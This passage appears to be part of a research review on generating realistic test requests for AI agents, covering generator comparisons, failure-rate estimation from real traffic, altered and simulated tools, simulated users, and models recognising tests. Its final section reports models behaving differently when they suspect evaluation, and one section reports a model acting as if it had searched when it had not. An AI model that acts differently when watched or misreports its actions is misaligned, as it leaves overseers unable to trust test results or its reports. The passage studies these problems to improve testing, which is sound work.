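*PQR* suggests that a generator doesn't have to find fewer failures when its prompts must be realistic. It compared five targeted generators on a shopping assistant. PAIR and TAP rewrite individual questions until one makes the assistant fail, while GEPA and ACE improve the instruction used to generate the questions. The PQR system does both, and also adds advice to the instruction on what makes a question sound natural. A model judged whether the assistant's answers were helpful. People rated the realism of 50 questions from each method, mixed with questions from real shoppers.

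| Source of questions | Unhelpful answers | Realism (1 to 3) | Cost per question (PQR = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 32% | 1.51 | 2.8 |
| TAP | 33% | 1.55 | 1.6 |
| ACE | 40% | 1.66 | 1.1 |
| GEPA | 46% | 2.24 | 1.3 |
| PQR | 56% | 2.50 | 1.0 |
| Real shoppers | not reported | 2.69 | |

The methods that generated more realistic questions also got more unhelpful answers. For example, PQR generated a question asking how many audio inputs a television has and whether a 3.5mm cable would fit. The assistant gave the number of inputs but ignored the cable. Shoppers often ask two things at once, so the question is realistic as well as difficult.

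With only five methods, the pattern could be a coincidence. It also didn't fully hold in an additional experiment on unsafe answers, where PQR's questions were the most realistic but not the most successful. The table leaves out a plain prompt and the failure rate for real shoppers' questions. The assistant used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and might have answered, say, 40% of ordinary questions badly. In that case, most of PQR's 56% would come from the assistant's weakness, and a developer could have found many failures by replaying old questions.

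Other comparisons with plain prompting favour the targeted methods. SafeAudit, by Chen and colleagues, and the memory fuzzer U-Fuzz both found more failures than an unguided model, but nobody rated how realistic their inputs were.

### Does guidance still help with better models?

Elaborate test generators often make up for a weakness in the model, and newer models may not have that weakness. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) checked this for unit tests, which test small pieces of ordinary code. They took four test-writing tools developed when GPT-3.5 was among the best models available and reran them with newer models, such as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3. The tools split the code into parts, list the paths through it or point out which lines the tests have missed. The study compared them with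 a plain prompt on six Java projects.

The plain prompt did better than all four tools. Its tests ran 50% of the lines of code, compared with 42% for the best tool, and detected 34% of the small bugs planted in the code, compared with 28%. However, it made about 11,800 requests to the model, while one of the tools made 5,600. It also wasn't strictly a simple generator, because the model received the error messages from its tests and had up to five attempts to repair them.

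Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that earlier studies compared their tools with weak baselines. The same criticism applies to ToolFuzz. The simple generators it was compared with used a 2024 model and a short prompt with no instruction to write realistic requests. ToolFuzz's own prompt for correctness tests includes a list of phrases already used and an instruction not to repeat them, which the simple generators' prompts lack. No one seems to have repeated the comparison with a current model and a better prompt.

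Vikram (2026) asked in *Fuzzing with Agents?* whether a good generator still needs guidance while it runs. Claude Opus 4.5 read the code of seven Java libraries and wrote an input generator for each. Vikram ran these generators both with random generation and with coverage guidance, and did the same with generators that people had written for earlier studies.

With coverage guidance, the human-written generators reached 40% more code on average, and the gain was statistically significant for all seven libraries. For the generators written by Claude, the average change was between −0.1% and 2%, depending on the version, and was never significant.

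For example, the human-written generator for a compressed-file library produced random bytes, so it needed guidance to discover even the three letters that start every valid file. Claude's generator wrote the correct header and tables every time, which left little for guidance to improve. But Claude didn't always find the best approach. Its generators for a library that reads Java bytecode reached 54% less code than the human-written one, which used the library's own functions to build valid files.

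This doesn't mean that simple prompting is enough, because Claude could read the source code, run its generator and inspect the results, so it had far more information than the simple generators in the ToolFuzz experiment. Vikram found that knowing the input format can replace searching for it. ToolFuzz finds the format by tracing how a tool splits its argument, and a current model might be able to work it out by reading the code instead. Vikram's study measured how much code the inputs reached, not how many bugs they found. An agent's tool often has so little code that reaching all of it is easy, and it is harder to find a request that leads the agent to misuse the tool.

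### What would a fair comparison need?

A fair comparison would give every generator the same budget, in money or time, and count everything it uses, including direct tool calls, agent runs and the oracle. For complicated systems, *LLM-Based Test Generation* recommends a further control that spends the same budget on many samples from one model and selects the best. The simple generator should also have a current model and a carefully written prompt that at least describes the users, asks for requests they might send and lists the prompts already tried.

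All the generators need to be judged with the same oracle. People should check the failures it reports and a random sample of the runs it passed, since a generator can look poor only because the oracle missed failures that the generator triggered.

Comparisons should count distinct faults. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) shows how to do this with reasonable effort. It compared two systems that write tests for ordinary software. The researchers merged failures that had the same error type and message, ignoring details such as numbers. Two researchers independently classified 30 of the remaining failures from each system, and found that nine were real for the first system and four for the second. The second system had about twice as many distinct failures, so the estimated totals were close, at 190 and 170 real failures. Because the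 samples were small, the ranges were wide (104 to 300 and 69 to 385), and either system could have found more real failures.

Grouping failures by error message works for crashes but not for wrong answers, which have no message. A tester could instead group wrong answers by the change that would fix them, such as adding PubMed's date syntax to the documentation.

People who don't know which method wrote a prompt should then rate whether a user might send it. The raters should see real requests in the same pile, as in *PQR*, because real users' questions don't get perfect scores either. They should rate the prompts behind the true failures, since invalid prompts can be much more common there than among all the prompts. If a method reports $D$ distinct failures, of which a share $t$ are true, and a share $v$ of the true ones come from realistic prompts, the number that matters is

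$$R = D \times t \times v$$

For instance, if a generator reports 200 distinct failures, 60% of them are true, and 30% of the true ones are realistic, it has found 36 realistic failures. A generator that reports only 80 distinct failures has found about 58 realistic ones if 80% are true and 90% of the true ones are realistic. For ToolFuzz's correctness tests, Milev and colleagues measured only $t$.

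Finally, the whole experiment has to be repeated, because luck strongly affects what a search finds. When Sorokin and colleagues tested the safety of GPT-OSS-120B, their original search found an average of 155 failures over six runs, with a standard deviation of 65. ToolFuzz's 41 distinct runtime errors and the simple generators' 38 and 42 are too close to rank without repeats. Each repeat has to include generating new tests, because a model might write quite different ones the next time. If money is short, five complete runs on a dozen tools would be more informative than a single run on 65.

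## What does a generated failure show about an agent in use?

A failure on a valid generated request shows that the agent can fail in that way. It doesn't show how often users will encounter the failure, because the requests come from a generator rather than from users. ToolFuzz's 622 true correctness failures came from 2,521 prompts, but that doesn't mean a quarter of users' requests would fail.

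### From failures to a failure rate

To work out a rate, a tester has to sort requests into kinds and learn two things about each kind: what share of users' requests it makes up, and how often the agent fails on it. If $w_k$ is the share of kind $k$ and $f_k$ is its chance of failing, the failure rate in use is

$$r = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

Take an invented map agent with three weaknesses. It always fails on overlong addresses, which make up 0.1% of requests. It fails on half of the requests that abbreviate a place name, which make up 4%. It also always fails on fictional places, which make up 0.001%. Everything else succeeds. The rate in use is

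$$0.001 \times 1 + 0.04 \times 0.5 + 0.00001 \times 1 = 0.02101,$$

or 2.1%. Now suppose that a generator produces these three kinds of request in the ratio 30:10:60, and nothing else. It sees a failure rate of $0.30 + 0.05 + 0.60 = 95\%$.

| Kind of request | Share of users' requests | Share of users' failures | Share of generator's requests | Share of generator's failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
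| Overlong address | 0.1% | 4.8% | 30% | 31.6% |
| Abbreviated place name | 4% | 95.2% | 10% | 5.3% |
| Fictional place | 0.001% | 0.05% | 60% | 63.2% |
| Everything else | 95.899% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A developer who started with the most common failure in the generator's reports would fix how the agent handles fictional places. This would lower the failure rate on generated prompts from 95% to 35%, but the failure rate for users would still be 2.1%. Fixing how the agent handles abbreviations instead would lower the users' rate to 0.1%, while the rate on generated prompts would still be 90%.

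The generator's runs can still help to estimate the rate. About half of the abbreviated requests in those runs fail, and the developer can multiply that fraction by the share of such requests in the logs. This works only if the generator's abbreviations are like the ones people type. A generator that searches for failures will tend to pick the most confusing abbreviations, which makes $f_k$ look too high.

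The estimate also leaves out every kind of request that the generator never sends. If 1% of the ordinary requests failed, the rate in use would be 3.1% instead of 2.1%, and tests from this generator would not reveal the difference. A random sample of 1,000 real requests would cover ordinary requests but would probably miss rare kinds. It would contain about 21 failures, nearly all from abbreviations, and would have only a 1% chance of including a fictional place.

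### Forecasts from real traffic

The shares have to come from records of use, and they can differ greatly from what test writers assume. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) examines 4,782 sessions in which software engineers worked with a coding agent. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, but they made up well under half of the messages in the real sessions with at least three messages. The engineers also wanted the agent to explain code, make plans and review changes. A message isn't the same as a task, since one bug fix may lead to several questions, but a high score on SWE-Bench Pro is still weak evidence of how well an agent would handle much of what these engineers asked for.

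Some benchmarks now take their tasks from real use. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real scientific requests, describes one called RealClawBench. It has 281 tasks sampled from developers' sessions with agents, each with a rebuilt environment and results checked by a program. The best of 14 models solved 65.8% of them. Because a program must be able to check every task, the benchmark probably excludes many requests for explanations or advice. K-Bench keeps requests as received and uses judges for all the marking.

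*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, is the most direct test of whether real traffic predicts failures. The researchers took random conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. A model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the newer model's release, the researchers counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in real use.

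They compared these forecasts with ones based on "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Such a collection resembles a generator's list of failures. The comparison covered the kinds of forbidden content that both methods forecast. When the frequency of one of these changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts from random conversations got the direction right 92% of the time and those from challenging prompts 54%, barely above chance.

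Forecasting the rate itself was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was for a failure in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the real one, not to changes in what users asked, so a test can mislead even when its requests are realistic.

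A random sample of conversations can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, which amounts to applying the weights in the formula above.

A tester without private logs can use public ones, such as WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. But WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and don't include requests to agents with many tools.

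### Repairing the documentation

A developer repairing a tool needs to know less about how often a failure occurs. An input that repeats the word "library" four hundred times reveals the map tool's undocumented limit. Documenting that limit also helps the person looking for a quiet library with step-free access.

Milev and colleagues tested whether ToolFuzz's failures are useful in this way. They had a language model rewrite a tool's documentation after seeing the failing prompts and, for comparison, without seeing them. An agent based on GPT-4o-mini then attempted tasks that neither ToolFuzz nor the rewriting model had seen. The table gives the share it passed.

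| Tool | Original documentation | Rewritten without failures | Rewritten without failures, with source code | Rewritten with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 21.5% | 25.4% | 19.7% | 30.4% |
| File toolkit | 22.2% | 30.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% |
| GitHub toolkit | 62.6% | 64.5% | not reported | 68.8% |

Rewriting alone often helps, so the gain from the failures is the difference between the last column and rewriting without them. This gain is 5 percentage points for the terminal tool, about 4 for the GitHub toolkit, and 3 for the file toolkit, or 1.5 compared with the version that used the source code.

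These gains are small given how few tasks there were. The GitHub benchmark has 54 tasks, and only some were in the test set, so a gain of 4 points is about two tasks at most. ToolFuzz also received the benchmark's training tasks as context, so its failing prompts may have shown the rewriting model what sort of tasks to expect. That could have helped even if the agent had handled those prompts correctly. Giving the model a similar set of prompts on which the agent succeeded would have tested this. Still, all three tools improved, and it would be surprising if examples of failure didn't help at all.

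The PubMed tool gives clearer evidence for a single fault. After Milev and colleagues added the date syntax to the tool's documentation, the agent used that syntax in its query, and the request for cancer papers from 2020 returned a paper from November 2020.

### Altered tool responses

A tester can also keep the request the same and change what a tool returns, to see how the agent handles a timeout or a wrong value. The change may not be the cause of a failure in such a test, because agents also fail when their tools work.

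This can distort the results badly, as *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found with seven models and a set of simulated tools. Each task ran twice. In the second run, a program replaced one argument of the first tool call with a wrong value that the tool would still accept. For example, it changed London to Manchester, so the agent received the wrong city's weather. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. A tester who saw only the altered runs might attribute all the wrong answers to the replacement, but it raised the share by only 22 points. Three model judges compared the answers with the task descriptions instead of the correct answers, and detected a rise of only 2.5 points on the same pairs.

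*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a tool for developers. It runs the agent once with working tools and saves every tool response. It then runs the task again, replaying the saved responses but changing only one. If the developer has a possible fix, a third run tests it against the same change.

In one AgentCheck example, a user asks for the current population of India. AgentCheck replaces the tool's real response, about 1.43 billion for 2024, with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three of the five agents tested gave the census figure as current, although the response included the year. Silent faults like this one, in which a tool returns bad data without an error, caused the most trouble. The best agent passed 105 of the 120 tests overall, but only 29 of the 40 with silent faults.

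Mazumder and Lia set the models' temperature to 0 and repeated 36 of the tests. The results were the same every time, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences between runs. An agent with more random output would need several runs of each kind.

A fix that passes the third run may still be narrow. Retrying failed calls raised the weakest agent's score on timeouts from 3 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, because the injected timeout affected only one call and the retry got the real response. Retrying wouldn't help during a long outage. It didn't help with outdated data either, where the score went from 4 to 3. Mazumder and Lia warn that a confirmed fix covers only one fault in one scenario.

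Paired runs can show that a false response caused a failure, but not whether the agent had any reason to doubt the response. SSCBench (He et al.) examined this using a tool that reports that it has changed a flight reservation when it hasn't. The agent can discover the truth by looking up the reservation again. It relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. It saw evidence against the report before using it in only 17 of those runs. In 27 the evidence came later, and in 57 it never came.

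Whether an agent sees the evidence in time depends largely on its habits. GPT-5.6 Luna looked up the reservation before using the report in all 29 of its runs, and relied on the false report only once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never looked it up in 30 runs and relied on the report every time. Those runs are good evidence that DeepSeek-V4-Pro doesn't check, but they don't show what it would do if it saw contrary evidence. The test's design also matters. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, the number of runs in which agents relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115.

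Timing also affected whether the agents corrected themselves. The agent had dropped the false claim by the end in 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, but in only 3 of the 17 where it came early. This difference makes sense, because an agent that relied on the report after seeing the evidence had already overlooked that evidence once.

### Simulated tools

Some testers have a language model generate all the tool responses, which saves them from building the tools and keeps the agent from deleting real files. Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced an early system of this kind, ToolEmu, in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023). From human reviews, they estimated that 68.8% of the failures it found would be valid failures in the real world, which means the other 31% would lead a developer to look for problems that don't exist.

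Simulators have improved since then, mainly because testers give them more information. Williams and colleagues simulated tools for coding agents inside OpenAI. They showed a model a real continuation of a session and a simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the model picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. Then they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the rate to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

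This figure isn't comparable with ToolEmu's, because a model made the judgement and because a simulation can look real without producing real failures. The researchers also found that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in the simulation and in real sessions. But few testers outside large companies have such detailed records, and ToolEmu's main attraction was that it needed none.

### Simulated users

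How often an agent fails on a kind of request also depends on what the user does next. If someone asks for a supermarket near "SJ" and the agent asks which city they mean, some users will answer and others will give up. In many tests, a language model plays the user.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with 451 people. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful ones. A developer who relied on the most helpful simulated customers would expect the agent to fail in 22% of conversations, but it failed in 36% of those with people.

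The simulated customers were easier to deal with than the human ones. GPT-4o, playing the customer, was polite in 49% of its messages and brief in 1%, while people were polite in 15% and brief in 29%. The models also tended to supply names, order numbers and dates at the start, so the agent didn't have to ask for them.

In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, simulated customers made the agent look worse than human customers did on the hardest tasks, and better on some of the others. The researchers also examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers, but for only 24% of those with people. With people, the customer was usually at fault, often because they misunderstood something or did only part of what the task required.

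But the people in both studies were also playing a part, following instructions that described what a customer wanted. Someone who forgets half of the instructions counts as a user who made a mistake, but real customers can't make that mistake because they have no instructions. The human results only approximate real use, though they are closer to it than the simulated ones.

A single rate can also hide differences between users. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers also predicted results less accurately for the second group. In the formula, a request's chance of failing can therefore depend on who sends it.

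Making a simulated user more human is difficult. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how people had behaved in their study and asked it to behave the same way. Some of its behavior became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Measuring the similarity is hard too. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) damaged a simulated user in ten ways, for example by giving it the wrong goal or telling it to approve broken work, and checked whether the scores from four existing evaluation methods went down. No method detected more than six of the ten defects, and some overall scores were higher when the simulated user was told to accept broken work. The researchers' own method detected all ten, but they developed it in response to these gaps, so it may do less well on defects they didn't think of.

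Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest a practical approach for most developers, which is to test widely with simulated users and then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that a request is a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it to classify each as a test or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. Typical signs of a test were exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

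A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. In tests of whether the model would scheme or cheat, its reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the test. In real use, the figure was 0.018%. The researchers found no such remarks in ordinary tests of ability, such as coding problems. A request for the nearest supermarket therefore probably won't make an agent think it is being tested, but tests like SafeAudit's, which tempt an agent to do harm, might.

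Looking only for remarks about being tested can miss cases where a model recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a new model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

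*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that the bias can go in either direction. A model might behave well because it treats the situation as monitored, or badly because it treats the situation as a simulation without real consequences. For example, if a generated request is to delete a folder in an obviously fake file system, the agent might skip the confirmation it would ask a real user for. The tester would then report a failure that users would never see.

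Some suspicion of being tested is unavoidable. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that models don't yet do many risky tasks in real use, so a model given one has good reason to suspect a test. This suspicion matters less if the tasks are the same in testing and in use, because the model would then be equally suspicious in both.

A developer can therefore compare safety tests with real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counted how often the model's output mentioned being tested in each. The rates were similar except in tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety rules), where the output sometimes mentioned that the user was attempting one. Testers could also mix generated requests with real ones and ask a model which are tests. If it picked out 90% of the generated requests and 5% of the real ones,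 the generator would need work before anyone used the failures its requests cause to predict what users will see.
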